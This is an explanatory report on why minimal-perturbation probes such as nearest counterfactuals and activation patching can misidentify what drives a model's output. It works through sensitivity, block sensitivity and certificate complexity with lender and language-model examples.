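# Why minimal-perturbation probes can fail to reveal what drives a model's behaviour

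## What a minimal-perturbation probe asks, and what it leaves unasked

A minimal-perturbation probe is a test in which an auditor makes the smallest available change to an AI model or its input, such as changing one word in a loan application or one of the many small computing units inside the model, and records whether the output changes. The result can mislead auditors, who commonly treat whatever they changed as the driver of the output if the output flips and as irrelevant if it doesn't. Removing a feature can flip the output even though that feature alone could never have produced it. And if either of two features is enough to produce the output, removing them one at a time changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant. The theory of Boolean functions, a part of theoretical computer science, has exact measures for both problems, including sensitivity (how many single changes would flip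 the output) and certificate complexity (how many features are enough to determine the output).

### A decision as a function of switches

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) treats a model as a Boolean function, a rule that takes n yes/no values and returns one yes/no value. In its hypothetical example, a journal lets a machine-learning system accept or reject papers. The features are facts such as "has more than ten pages", and the output is the decision.

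The auditor has to turn most text into a list of yes/no features. In the sentence "The applicant has a steady job and no debts", for example, the auditor picks a replacement, perhaps a blank, for each of the nine words. Each feature is on if the original word is kept and off if it is replaced. That gives 2^9 = 512 versions of the sentence, and the model's decision on each of them defines a Boolean function of nine features. This function depends on the replacements as well as the model, so other replacements would give a different function.

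The same trick works inside a language model, with components in place of words. An attention head is a unit that copies information from other positions in the text to the present one, a neuron is a single number the model computes along the way, and a logit is the raw score the model gives each word that could come next. Heads can specialise. In the older model BERT, some attend to the direct objects of verbs and others to the determiners of nouns, according to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026). In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) invented a toy example that involves all three components. In it, the model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" because a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the combination raises the logit of "Prize".

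To switch a component off, researchers mostly use activation patching, which means replacing a component's internal value in one run of the model with its value from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the steps. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal values. Then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one chosen component with the saved value. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component handles the difference between the two landmarks. Everything else stays as it was: in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), for instance, the patch overwrites one head's output at one position while all other heads and positions run unmodified. (Researchers can copy from a corrupted run into a clean one or the reverse, which they call noising and denoising, and the direction matters for what they find.)

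The value used to switch neurons "off" can decide the result. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the margin, the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, by 27%. Giving them the values they take on other capital questions changed almost nothing. These neurons hold nearly the same value on every question, so setting them to zero removed a constant signal that the answer depended on. There was no sign that it removed information about the particular city.

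Reducing the output to yes or no also hides how much each component contributes. In most models, many components each shift a logit slightly. If the auditor records only whether the answer flipped, a real contributor can look irrelevant because its shift did not cross the threshold, and a minor one can look decisive because it happened to come last. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous measures, especially the difference between two logits, when researchers are still searching for the relevant components.

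### Four protocols

Suppose the model has produced some output on some input. An auditor who wants to know which features mattered can proceed in at least four ways:

1. Report one nearest counterfactual: find the smallest change that flips the output, and report it.
2. Change every feature singly, and list the ones that flip the output.
3. Change all groups of features up to a fixed size, and list the groups that flip it.
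4. Hold a set of features fixed, vary all the others, and see whether the output ever moves.

The nearest counterfactual is the minimal-perturbation probe that people outside the field are most likely to meet. A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to differ. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions about people. Its standard example is a loan that the lender refused at an income of £30,000 but would have granted at £45,000. In the paper's account, the explanation ideally changes as little as possible and so describes the "closest possible world" in which the result is different.

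Which counterfactual is closest depends on the chosen measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. For one student, whose predicted grade was a little above average, they computed the smallest change to the inputs that would lower the prediction to the average. Under plain squared distance, the grade average fell from 3.1 to 1.5 and the exam score barely changed. Under a distance that scales each feature by its typical spread, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell from 39 to 34. An auditor who reports only the nearest counterfactual would name grades in the first case and the exam in the second, for the same student and network.

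Changing features one at a time takes one run of the model per feature. Researchers studying model components usually start this way, testing each layer, head and position in turn. Testing groups of features takes many more runs. With 100 features, there are 166,750 groups of up to three and more than 10^30 groups of any size. Yavuz could test every subset of the 12 chosen neurons because there are only 4,096 subsets.

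A different kind of test holds a set of features or components fixed and varies the rest. In the journal example of Barceló and colleagues, the editor might tell the author that the system rejected the paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of everything else in it. To check that claim, one would keep the length and the font and vary the rest of the paper. For components, one would leave a circuit (a subset of components that someone claims carries out the task) unchanged and overwrite everything outside it.

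Auditors have good reasons to prefer small changes. Changing one feature at a time takes little compute, a report that names one or two features is short, and the altered input stays close to something the model might really receive. The reward function of *CounterFlowNet* (2026), a method for generating counterfactuals, includes a term that favours fewer changes and reaches its maximum only when at most one feature changes. It is less certain how much small changes help readers. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals. Standard measures, including the number of changed features, related only weakly to the ratings, though the study was only large enough to detect strong relations reliably.

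### Necessity and sufficiency

The four protocols test either necessity or sufficiency. A feature is necessary if the output would change without it, and a set of features is sufficient if the output would stay the same when only those features were kept. Finding the nearest counterfactual, changing single features and changing small groups of features all test necessity, and only holding a set fixed while varying the rest tests sufficiency.

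Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, attach a Latin tag to each. A necessity test works *ceteris paribus*, all other things being equal: the auditor alters the features in question and leaves the others where they are. A sufficiency test works *selectis paribus*, selected things being equal: the auditor pins the features in question and lets the others go anywhere. Written out for a set S of features at an input x, with the definitions that Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, also use:

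- Changing S can flip the output if there is *some* setting of the features in S which, with all other features at their present values, gives an output other than f(x).
- S is sufficient if *every* setting of the features outside S, with S at its present values, gives the output f(x).

One example is enough to establish the former, but the latter covers all combinations of the remaining features, so a single exception refutes it.

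A set of features S fails to be sufficient exactly when changing only features outside S can flip the output, so an auditor who tested groups of every size would also learn about sufficiency. But a claim that five of a model's 100 features suffice covers changes to as many as 95 features at once, and an auditor who stops at groups of two or three has not tested it.

Terminology varies between authors. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) borrows "but-for cause" from work on causation for a feature whose change alone flips the output, and matches counterfactual methods with necessity in this sense. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) uses "sufficient reason" for feature values that suffice to *change* a decision. In this report, a sufficient set is always one that suffices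 to *keep* the decision.

### A worked example with four features

Suppose a lender approves a loan when the applicant has a steady income (x1) and at least one of three securities: a house (x2), savings (x3) or a guarantor (x4). The lender's rule is then f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3 OR x4). For an applicant who has all four, every feature is on and so is the output, meaning the loan is approved.

Switching off x1 turns the output off, because an AND needs both sides on. Switching off only x2, x3 or x4 doesn't change the output, because the other two keep the OR on. Testing single changes therefore finds only x1, and {x1} is also the one nearest counterfactual, at a distance of one change. Testing pairs reveals nothing new, because any pair containing x1 flips the output through x1 alone, and any other pair leaves one input on, which keeps the OR on. The auditor finds {x2, x3, x4}, which flips the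 output while x1 stays on, only when testing groups of three.

With x1 held on, there are eight settings of x2, x3 and x4. The output stays on in seven of them but goes off when all three are off, so x1 alone is not sufficient. With x1 and x2 both held on, the output is on in all four settings of x3 and x4, so those two are sufficient together. Every sufficient set must include x1, because switching x1 off always turns the output off, and must also include at least one of x2, x3 and x4. The smallest sufficient sets are therefore {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and {x1, x4}.

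| Protocol | What the auditor finds when all four features are on |
|---|---|
| 1. One nearest counterfactual | {x1} |
| 2. Single changes | {x1} |
| 3. Groups of up to two | {x1}, and pairs that contain it |
| 3. Groups of up to three | also {x2, x3, x4} |
| 4. Hold a set, vary the rest | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and {x1, x4} are the smallest sets that keep the output on |

"Without your steady income we would have refused you" is true of this lender. Someone who took it for the whole rule would expect the lender to approve a second applicant with a steady income and no security, but the lender would refuse.

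Sampling can miss the gap as well. An auditor who held x1 on and set each of the other three features on or off with equal chance would see the output stay on seven times in eight. With ten alternatives in the OR instead of three, it would stay on 1,023 times in 1,024. Bassan and colleagues discuss relaxed definitions under which a set is sufficient if the output stays the same with at least a chosen probability. With a threshold of 85%, x1 alone would count as sufficient.

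A model can behave like this without an explicit OR. Mothilal and colleagues use a weighted sum of three features, 0.4x1 + 0.1x2 + 0.1x3, and the output is on when the sum reaches 0.5. Since x1 alone gives only 0.4, x2 or x3 must also be on. Adding a fourth feature with weight 0.1 gives exactly the function above.

The outcome also depends on where the auditor starts. If x3 and x4 are off to begin with, the applicant has only an income and a house. Switching off either one flips the output, and {x1, x2} is the only smallest sufficient set, so single changes recover it in full. Ignatiev and colleagues work through a similar case, (x1 AND x2) OR x3 with only x1 on. The output is off, and switching on either x2 or x3 turns it on. The only minimal sufficient set for the "off" output is {x2, x3}. Single changes failed at the all-on input because switching off any one of x2, x3 and x4 left the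 other two on, which was enough to keep the output on.

This matters for discrimination audits, where it is easy to read too much into a clean result. In the law-school network, under the scaled distance, the nearest counterfactuals for the two black students in a sample of five changed both their race and their exam score. Those for the three white students changed only the exam score. An auditor who had seen only those three would have found no evidence that the network used race, although it did. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

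Components can cover for one another in the same way. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They measured how far the model's next-word probabilities shifted, with zero meaning no change. Removing all six neurons gave a median shift of 4.99. The median was only 0.053 when they kept the six, along with four neurons that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts, and removed every other neuron in the same six layers. This is a weaker test than sufficiency as defined above, because it only sets the other neurons to zero and does not try other combinations of values. With those other neurons still off, they then removed the six one at a time on 100 prompts. The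 average shift stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 whichever neuron they removed, compared with 0.06 with all six in place. Testing only single removals from that starting point would therefore have made each of the six look unimportant, even though the prediction depended on them as a group.

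## Sensitivity and block sensitivity: changing one feature or a group

The function x1 OR x2, with both features on, is about the simplest case in which changing one feature at a time does not affect the output. The output turns off only when both features are turned off.

The theory of Boolean functions describes the situation with two numbers. The sensitivity of f at an input x, written s(f,x), is the number of single features whose change flips the output. For the OR with both features on, it is 0. The second number needs the idea of a sensitive block, which is a set of features that flips the output when all of them change together. The block sensitivity, bs(f,x), is the largest number of sensitive blocks one can pick without using any feature twice. The OR has one such block, {x1, x2}, so its block sensitivity at this input is 1. With x^B for the input x after every feature in B has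 changed, the definitions are:

- s(f,x) is the number of features i for which f(x^{i}) differs from f(x).
- B is a sensitive block at x if f(x^B) differs from f(x).
- bs(f,x) is the largest k for which x has k sensitive blocks with no feature in common.

A feature that flips the output by itself is a sensitive block of one, so bs(f,x) is never smaller than s(f,x).

A sensitive block is minimal if no smaller part of it flips the output. In the lender's rule from the previous section, x1 AND (x2 OR x3 OR x4), an applicant with all four features has two minimal sensitive blocks, {x1} and {x2, x3, x4}. The pair {x1, x2} also flips the output but isn't minimal, because x1 does it alone. At this input s is 1 and bs is 2. Counting only minimal blocks gives the same block sensitivity, because blocks that don't overlap still don't overlap after each is shrunk to a minimal one.

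A block is sensitive if changing *all* its members flips the output, whereas in the previous section we asked whether *some* setting of a group flips it. These tests can disagree about a particular group. For example, if the output is on when exactly one of x1 and x2 is on, and both are currently off, then changing one flips the output but changing both doesn't. *Nearly Tight Bounds on the Block Number of Boolean Functions* (Chakraborty and Gál, 2026) shows that both tests give the same block sensitivity. If some setting of a group flips the output, the features it changes form a sensitive block inside the group.

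Testing groups of words is useful because changing a phrase can change the meaning when changing any one of its words cannot. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) adapts block sensitivity to text for this reason. Its version takes into account how probable each replacement is, as well as whether a flip is possible in principle.

### One input and all inputs

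Sensitivity s(f,x) and block sensitivity bs(f,x) are measured at a single input x. The global sensitivity s(f) is the largest value of s(f,x) over all inputs, and the global block sensitivity bs(f) is the largest value of bs(f,x). For the OR of two features, the input with both off has sensitivity 2, because switching on either feature turns the output on, so s(f) = bs(f) = 2. When both features are on, switching off just one doesn't change the output.

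The same holds for every monotone function, meaning one in which switching a feature on can never switch the output off. Nisan proved that s(f) and bs(f) are equal for all such functions. To see why, suppose the output is off at x, and k non-overlapping minimal blocks would each turn it on. Because the function is monotone, these blocks consist of features that are off at x. We then switch on features one at a time, keeping the output off, until switching on any remaining feature would turn it on. Every feature that is still off is now sensitive. Each of the k blocks must contain at least one of these features, because a block with all its features on would have turned the output on. The blocks don't overlap, so the new input has at least k sensitive features. If the output is on at x, the same argument works with on and off swapped.

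An auditor can therefore learn a lot about a monotone model from single changes, provided they start from the right input. The lender's rule is monotone. Changing one feature at a time did not reveal the three securities for the applicant who had them all, but it does reveal each one for an applicant with a steady income and no security.

Functions that aren't monotone can keep sensitivity low at every input. The question of how low came out of work on parallel computers. In the 1980s Cook, Dwork and Reischuk studied machines in which many processors share one memory, and any number of them may read a memory cell at the same time but only one may write to it. As Hatami, Kulkarni and Pankratov (2011) recount in *Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture*, they showed that the number of steps such a machine needs to compute f is at least proportional to the logarithm of s(f). Nisan (1991), in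 *CREW PRAMs and decision trees*, introduced block sensitivity and got a full answer. The number of steps is proportional to the logarithm of bs(f), up to a constant factor. That left open whether the two measures could differ much, and Rubinstein (1995), in *Sensitivity vs. Block Sensitivity of Boolean Functions*, answered with a function whose block sensitivity is half the square of its sensitivity. (Huang's theorem of 2019 puts a limit on how far apart they can be.)

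### Rubinstein's function with 100 features

Consider a function of 100 features, each on or off, arranged in ten rows of ten. Each row consists of five fixed pairs: the first and second features, the third and fourth, and so on. A row is good if exactly two of its features are on and those two form a pair. The output is on if at least one row is good. The function isn't monotone, because switching on a third feature in the only good row turns the output off.

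Let x be the input with every feature off. Switching on any one of the 100 features leaves its row with a single feature on, so the row isn't good and the output stays off. Therefore s(f,x) = 0. Switching on both features in any of the 50 pairs turns the output on, and no two pairs share a feature. Since every block needs at least two features, there can't be more than 50 non-overlapping blocks, so bs(f,x) = 50.

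Other starting points give very different readings of the same function:

| Starting input | s(f,x) | Smallest group that flips the output | bs(f,x) | Minimal sensitive blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features off | 0 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the first feature of every row on | 10 | 1 | 20 | 50 |
| One good row, everything else off | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten good rows | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 billion |

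No input has a sensitivity above 10. Suppose first that the output is on. If two or more rows are good, a single change can spoil only one of them, so the output stays on. If exactly one row is good, changing any of its ten features spoils it: switching off a member of the pair leaves one feature on, and switching on any of the other eight leaves three. Changes in other rows can't turn the output off, so the sensitivity is 10.

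Now suppose that the output is off. Changing one feature can turn it on only by making some row good. Two different good patterns for the same row differ in four places, because each has its own two features on, but the patterns produced by two different single changes differ in only two. Each row therefore has at most one feature that can make it good, so with ten rows the total is again at most ten.

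The global block sensitivity is 50. When the output is off, a minimal block makes one row good. Non-overlapping blocks in the same row must produce different patterns, and there are only five patterns, so ten rows give at most 50 blocks. When the output is on, every sensitive block must change at least one feature in each good row, and a row has only ten features, so there are at most ten non-overlapping blocks. Ambainis and Sun (2011), in *New separation between s(f) and bs(f)*, analyse the construction one row at a time. A row that isn't good has sensitivity at most 1 but can have block sensitivity 5. Joining ten rows by an OR multiplies both measures by ten when the output is off, so the totals are 10 and 50.

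An auditor who suspects that pairs matter could try random ones. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 50 flip the output from the all-off input, so a random pair has about a 1% chance of working. The auditor would have to try about 300 random pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. With n features, the chance that a random pair works is 1/(n − 1), so it falls to about one in 10,000 when there are 10,000 features.

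A much smaller function has a gap that no choice of starting input removes. It has four features in a line, and its output is on when their values are in sorted order, either rising or falling, as in 0011 or 1000 (1 is on, 0 is off). At 0000, changing the second or third feature flips the output. Changing the first or fourth alone doesn't, because 1000 and 0001 are still sorted, but changing both gives 1001, which isn't. This input therefore has two sensitive features and three non-overlapping blocks that flip the output, and checking all 16 inputs shows that s(f) = 2 and bs(f) = 3. Virza (2010), in *Sensitivity versus block sensitivity of Boolean functions*, searched by computer for every combination of the two measures in functions of up to 12 features. The smallest functions with a global gap have four features, and a function with 12 features can have a sensitivity of 4 and a block sensitivity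 of 8.

### How large a group the auditor must try

Sensitivity also limits the size of minimal blocks: a minimal sensitive block never has more than s(f) features. The proof takes three steps.

1. Let B be a minimal sensitive block at x. Changing all of B flips the output, so f(x^B) differs from f(x).
2. Pick any feature i in B and change it back. The features that remain changed are a smaller part of B, and since B is minimal, they don't flip the output. The output therefore returns to f(x).
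3. So at the altered input x^B, every member of B flips the output by itself. The sensitivity at x^B is at least the size of B, and no input has a sensitivity above s(f).

For example, flipping the OR's block {x1, x2} changes both features from on to off, and each feature is sensitive at the resulting input. Flipping the lender's block {x2, x3, x4} leaves an applicant with only an income, and adding any one of the three securities would restore the approval.

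So if any change can flip the output from x, some group of at most s(f) features can do it, and an auditor who tests every group up to that size will find all the minimal ones. An auditor who tests only smaller groups may find nothing. In Rubinstein's function with ten good rows, the output turns off only when all ten are spoiled, so no group of nine or fewer features has any effect. Here s(f) is ten, so testing up to the bound would find the groups that work. But 100 features have about 19 trillion groups of up to ten, and only about one in 1,700 of the groups of exactly ten flips the output.

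The bound also requires the maximum sensitivity over all inputs, which the auditor usually doesn't know. Changing each feature once measures only s(f,x), the sensitivity at the input under audit, and 100 yes/no features have about 10^30 possible inputs. A low s(f,x) can't replace the maximum. It is 0 for both the OR with both features on and Rubinstein's function with ten good rows, yet the smallest sensitive block has two features in the OR and ten in Rubinstein's function. An auditor who finds that no single change matters at an input therefore can't assume that testing pairs, or any other small groups, will be enough to find a change that does.

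The proof suggests a small addition to an audit, though this is an inference from the theorem and the theorists don't propose it. Once the auditor has found a group that flips the output, they can repeat the single changes from the altered input. If the group is minimal, changing any one of its members back will flip the output again, and changing some features outside the group may do so too. In Rubinstein's function, switching on one pair from the all-off input makes all ten features of that row sensitive, including the eight that must be off for the pair to flip the output. This takes one run per feature, the same as the first round of single changes.

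A minimal group also gives a lower bound on the sensitivity of the whole function. If an auditor finds a minimal group of six features, the function's sensitivity is at least six, even if the model looked insensitive at the original input.

### How many groups there are

Block sensitivity counts only blocks that don't overlap, so it can leave out most of the ways to flip an output. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Block Sensitivity and Certificate Complexity of Rotation Symmetric Boolean Functions*, give an example with six features in a ring. The output is on when the number of neighbouring pairs with both features on is odd. With everything off, no single change flips the output, but switching on any two neighbours does. These six pairs are the minimal sensitive blocks. At most three of them can be chosen without sharing a feature, so the block sensitivity at this input is 3.

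The block number at an input is the number of minimal sensitive blocks there, including blocks that overlap. Chakraborty and Gál prove that a function of sensitivity s has at most (6s)^ℓ minimal sensitive blocks of size up to ℓ at any input. At most s of these blocks contain a single feature, and the proof shows that allowing one more feature per block multiplies the maximum number of blocks by at most 6s.

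This bound doesn't depend on the number of features. If the sensitivity is 10, an input has at most 60^2 = 3,600 minimal blocks of one or two features. A model with 10,000 features has about 50 million pairs to search, so fewer than one in 10,000 can be a minimal sensitive pair.

For larger blocks the count can be enormous. One of Chakraborty and Gál's examples is an AND of several ORs, a rule that a lender could plausibly use. Suppose a lender sets ten requirements and accepts any of ten documents as proof of each. It refuses an applicant who has one document for each of seven requirements and none for the other three. To be approved, the applicant must add one document for each of the three, and there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ways to choose them. Each way is a minimal sensitive block of three features, and all 1,000 are equally near if distance means the number of changes. The function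 has a sensitivity of only 10. For an applicant with no documents, there are 10 billion minimal blocks.

In some functions, the number of minimal sensitive blocks grows exponentially with sensitivity. Suppose the output is on when at least half of the features are on, and all of them start off. With 20 features, any ten form a minimal sensitive block, so there are 184,756 such blocks, while the function's sensitivity is 11. With 40 features, there are about 138 billion blocks and the sensitivity is 21. Block sensitivity at the all-off input is 2 in both cases, because the features can be split into only two non-overlapping blocks of the required size.

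A single reported counterfactual may therefore be one of very many. This is an inference from the theorem to auditing, which applies because, for yes/no features, a nearest counterfactual (by number of changes) changes a sensitive block of the smallest possible size, and such a block is always minimal. The refused applicant who hears "with these three documents we would have approved you" has been told the truth, but another 27 documents would have served just as well. The statement gives no reason to think that those 27 are irrelevant or that these three are special.

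Trained models can have large counts too. Researchers in formal explanation call a group of features that can change the prediction a contrastive explanation. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) listed such groups, smallest first, for a model made of many decision trees and trained to tell handwritten threes from fives, stopping at 2,000 groups per image. For one image of a five, the groups ranged from one pixel to six, and several single pixels were each enough to change the prediction. Many pixels appeared in group after group, so the list was less varied than its length suggests. Still, an auditor who reported only the first group would miss at least 1,999 others. Pixels can take many values, which gives a model more ways to change its prediction than flipping the yes/no features in the theorem.

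### Shrinking a large group

Since small groups are hard to find by chance, an auditor might start with large ones. This works surprisingly well in Rubinstein's function. If the auditor starts from the all-off input and switches on 20 features at random, each row receives two on average. A given row has about a 32% chance of receiving exactly two. Those two then have a one-in-nine chance of being a pair that makes the row good, since five of the 45 possible pairs do. The chance that at least one of the ten rows is good is about 30%, compared with 1% when switching on a random pair.

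If changing 20 features together flips the output, the auditor still knows little about which of them mattered and has to shrink the group. The auditor can change features back one at a time, keep each reversal that leaves the output flipped, and stop when every further reversal would undo the flip. For Rubinstein's function at the all-off input, this method always ends with one of the 50 pairs.

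In other functions, the shrinking can stop too early. Chakraborty and Gál call a group a brick if, once the whole group has changed, changing any one member back alters the output. Every minimal sensitive block is a brick, but a brick needn't be minimal. For example, the parity function's output is on when an odd number of features are on. If all features start off and three are switched on, the output turns on. Switching any one of the three back off turns the output off, so the shrinking stops at three, even though each feature would have flipped the output alone. At every input, parity on n features has n minimal sensitive blocks and 2^n − 1 bricks.

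For monotone functions the two notions coincide, so the method always ends with a minimal block. If a model may not be monotone, an auditor has to test every smaller part of the group before calling it minimal, which can take up to 1,022 runs for a group of ten features. Shrinking a flipping group by this method leaves at most s(f) features whether or not the result is minimal, because the proof of that limit only uses the fact that changing back any one member restores the output.

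## Certificates: which features suffice for the decision

Sensitivity and block sensitivity count ways to change an output. A certificate, which the first section called a sufficient set, is a set of features that keeps the output the same when held at their present values, whatever values the other features take. In the lender's rule x1 AND (x2 OR x3 OR x4), with all four features on, a steady income and a house form a certificate for the approval.

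The certificate complexity of f at an input x, written C(f,x), is the size of the smallest certificate for x, and C(f) is the largest value of C(f,x) over all inputs. Buhrman and de Wolf (2000), in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, use the OR of n features as an example. If any feature is on, that feature alone is a certificate, so C(f,x) is 1. If every feature is off, switching any one of them on would change the output, so a certificate must contain all n features, and C(f) = n.

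A certificate is minimal if removing any one of its features leaves a set that no longer guarantees the output. Minimal certificates at the same input can differ in size. For x1 OR (x2 AND x3) with all three features on, both {x1} and {x2, x3} are minimal, and C(f,x), the size of the smallest certificate, is 1.

Certificates have other names in research on explaining machine-learning models. Darwiche and Hirth call a minimal certificate a "sufficient reason", and Ignatiev and colleagues call it an "abductive explanation". Barceló and colleagues used "sufficient reason" in their 2020 paper on the complexity of interpreting models. One of that paper's published reviews from the NeurIPS conference pointed out that a sufficient reason is the same as a certificate, and that such duplication often holds research back. Bernardo Subercaseaux, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, noted the correspondence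 in the introduction to Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*. Because the definitions agree, theorems about certificates apply directly to these explanations when the features are yes/no.

### Every certificate meets every sensitive block

The link between certificates and counterfactuals is exact. A set S is a certificate at x if and only if it shares at least one feature with every sensitive block at x. Ben-David, Hatami and Tal (2016), in *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates*, give a short proof:

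1. Suppose S shares no feature with some sensitive block B. Changing all of B flips the output and leaves S untouched, so S is not a certificate.
2. Suppose S is not a certificate. Then some input y agrees with x on S but has a different output. The features on which x and y differ form a sensitive block, and none of them is in S.

Every sensitive block contains a minimal one, so S only has to meet the minimal blocks. The minimal certificates are therefore the minimal sets that meet all of these blocks. With all four features on, the lender's rule has the minimal blocks {x1} and {x2, x3, x4}. A set that meets both must contain x1 and at least one of the other three features, so the smallest certificates are {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and {x1, x4}, the same three we found by checking every setting.

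Conversely, the minimal sensitive blocks are the minimal sets that share a feature with every certificate. If a set B shares a feature with every certificate, the features outside B cannot form a certificate. Some change within B must then flip the output, so B contains a sensitive block. We have just seen that every sensitive block shares a feature with every certificate.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* proved this duality for machine-learning models, using Reiter's 1980s results on diagnosing faulty systems. The duality holds for features with any number of values. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) uses it to look for small certificates of neural networks, because collecting the ways to flip an output often takes less computation than searching for a smallest certificate directly.

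The duality can also reveal mistakes. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* uses a small decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. The tree predicts "skip" for every long text and "read" for a short one if the thread is new or the author is known. For a short text by a known author in a new thread, the paper gives {short, new thread} as the only minimal explanation. But there are two minimal ways to flip this prediction: make the text long, or change both the thread and the author. A certificate must therefore contain the length and at least one of the other two features, so {short, known author} is a second minimal explanation, which the paper omits.

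An auditor who changes one feature at a time finds exactly the features that belong to *every* certificate. If changing a feature alone flips the output, that feature is a sensitive block of one, so every certificate must contain it. Otherwise, all the other features together form a certificate without it. In the lender's rule, only x1 belongs to every certificate.

A feature can also matter without being indispensable. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature belongs to some minimal certificate exactly when it belongs to some minimal sensitive block. The house, the savings and the guarantor each belong to at least one of both.

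An incomplete list of blocks can make certificates look smaller than they are. This is an inference from the theorem, since a set that meets every listed block may miss one the auditor hasn't found. If the auditor knows only the block {x1}, then the set {x1} meets every known block and looks sufficient. The size of the smallest set that meets every known block is therefore only a lower bound on C(f,x).

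### Between block sensitivity and certificate complexity

Block sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive blocks that can be chosen so that no two share a feature. Certificate complexity is the size of the smallest set that includes at least one feature from every sensitive block. If there are five non-overlapping sensitive blocks, a certificate needs a different feature for each, so it has at least five features. The same reasoning applies to any number of non-overlapping blocks, so bs(f,x) ≤ C(f,x).

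Block sensitivity, bs(f,x), and certificate complexity, C(f,x), can differ when blocks overlap. In a majority vote of three features that are all on, any two features form a minimal block. Any two of these blocks overlap, so bs(f,x) is 1, but no single feature is in all three, so C(f,x) is 2.

Ambainis, Prūsis and Vihrovs (2018), in *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity*, study a value in between, which one can reach from either side by allowing fractions:

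- Fractional block sensitivity gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B between 0 and 1, such that the blocks containing any given feature have a total weight of at most 1. It is the largest possible sum of all the w_B.
- Fractional certificate complexity gives each feature i a weight v_i between 0 and 1, such that the features in any sensitive block have a total weight of at least 1. It is the smallest possible sum of all the v_i.

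If the weights can only be 0 or 1, these definitions give back bs(f,x) and C(f,x). With fractions allowed, the block weights can never add up to more than the feature weights:

Σ_B w_B ≤ Σ_B w_B (Σ_{i in B} v_i) = Σ_i v_i (Σ_{B containing i} w_B) ≤ Σ_i v_i

The theory of linear programming adds that the best choices on both sides give the same total. Writing fbs(f,x) for this common value, we have

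s(f,x) ≤ bs(f,x) ≤ fbs(f,x) ≤ C(f,x).

For the majority of three, a weight of 1/2 on each pair gives 1.5, and so does a weight of 1/2 on each feature.

The fractional value can be far above block sensitivity. Suppose the features record, for each pair among 100 people, whether those two know each other, and the output is on if somebody knows everyone else. In the input x, nobody knows anybody. Each minimal block consists of the 99 pairs that include a given person. Any two of these blocks share the pair formed by their two central people, so bs(f,x) is 1. Each pair belongs to exactly two blocks, so every block can have weight 1/2, for a total of 50. The smallest certificate also has 50 features, because splitting the 100 people into 50 pairs of strangers is enough to show that nobody knows everyone. Ambainis and colleagues use a refined version of this function to build functions where the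 gap remains even when each measure is maximized over all inputs.

### Nisan's bound

Block sensitivity also limits certificate complexity from above, with the help of sensitivity. Nisan proved that

C(f,x) ≤ bs(f,x) · s(f).

The proof, as Buhrman and de Wolf present it, builds a certificate out of blocks:

1. Pick as many non-overlapping minimal sensitive blocks at x as possible. There are bs(f,x) of them.
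2. Let S be the set of all features in these blocks. If S were not a certificate, some sensitive block would share no feature with it. We could then add that block to the collection, which contradicts step 1.
3. So S is a certificate. Each block has at most s(f) features, as the previous section showed, so S has at most bs(f,x) · s(f).

This bound uses global sensitivity. When both features are on, x1 OR x2 has local sensitivity s(f,x) = 0, so a bound using that value would give a certificate of size 0, which is impossible because the output isn't constant.

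Step 2 only needs a collection of blocks to which no further block can be added, even if a different choice would have given more blocks. The proof therefore suggests a way to build a sufficient set from flipping groups, though Nisan did not propose this procedure. An auditor can collect non-overlapping minimal groups until no change to the remaining features flips the output, and the collected features then form a certificate. Knowing when to stop is difficult, because showing that no such change exists is itself a test of sufficiency. The certificate may also be larger than necessary. For the lender's rule, it contains all four features, although two are enough.

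### Errors in both directions

The size of the nearest counterfactual is a poor guide to how many features it takes to guarantee a decision. Suppose a lender asks for k documents and an applicant has all of them. The lender might require every document (an AND), accept any one of them (an OR), or look only at the first.

| Rule, with all k features on | Size of nearest counterfactual | Features that flip the output alone | C(f,x) |
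|---|---|---|---|
| AND of all k | 1 | k | k |
| OR of all k | k | 0 | 1 |
| Only x1 counts | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the AND rule, the lender can truthfully say "without your payslip we would have refused you", but an applicant who concludes that the payslip alone secured the loan overlooks the k − 1 other documents that were just as necessary. Under the OR rule, the nearest counterfactual removes all k documents. An applicant who concludes that approval required all of them is also wrong, because any one would have been enough.

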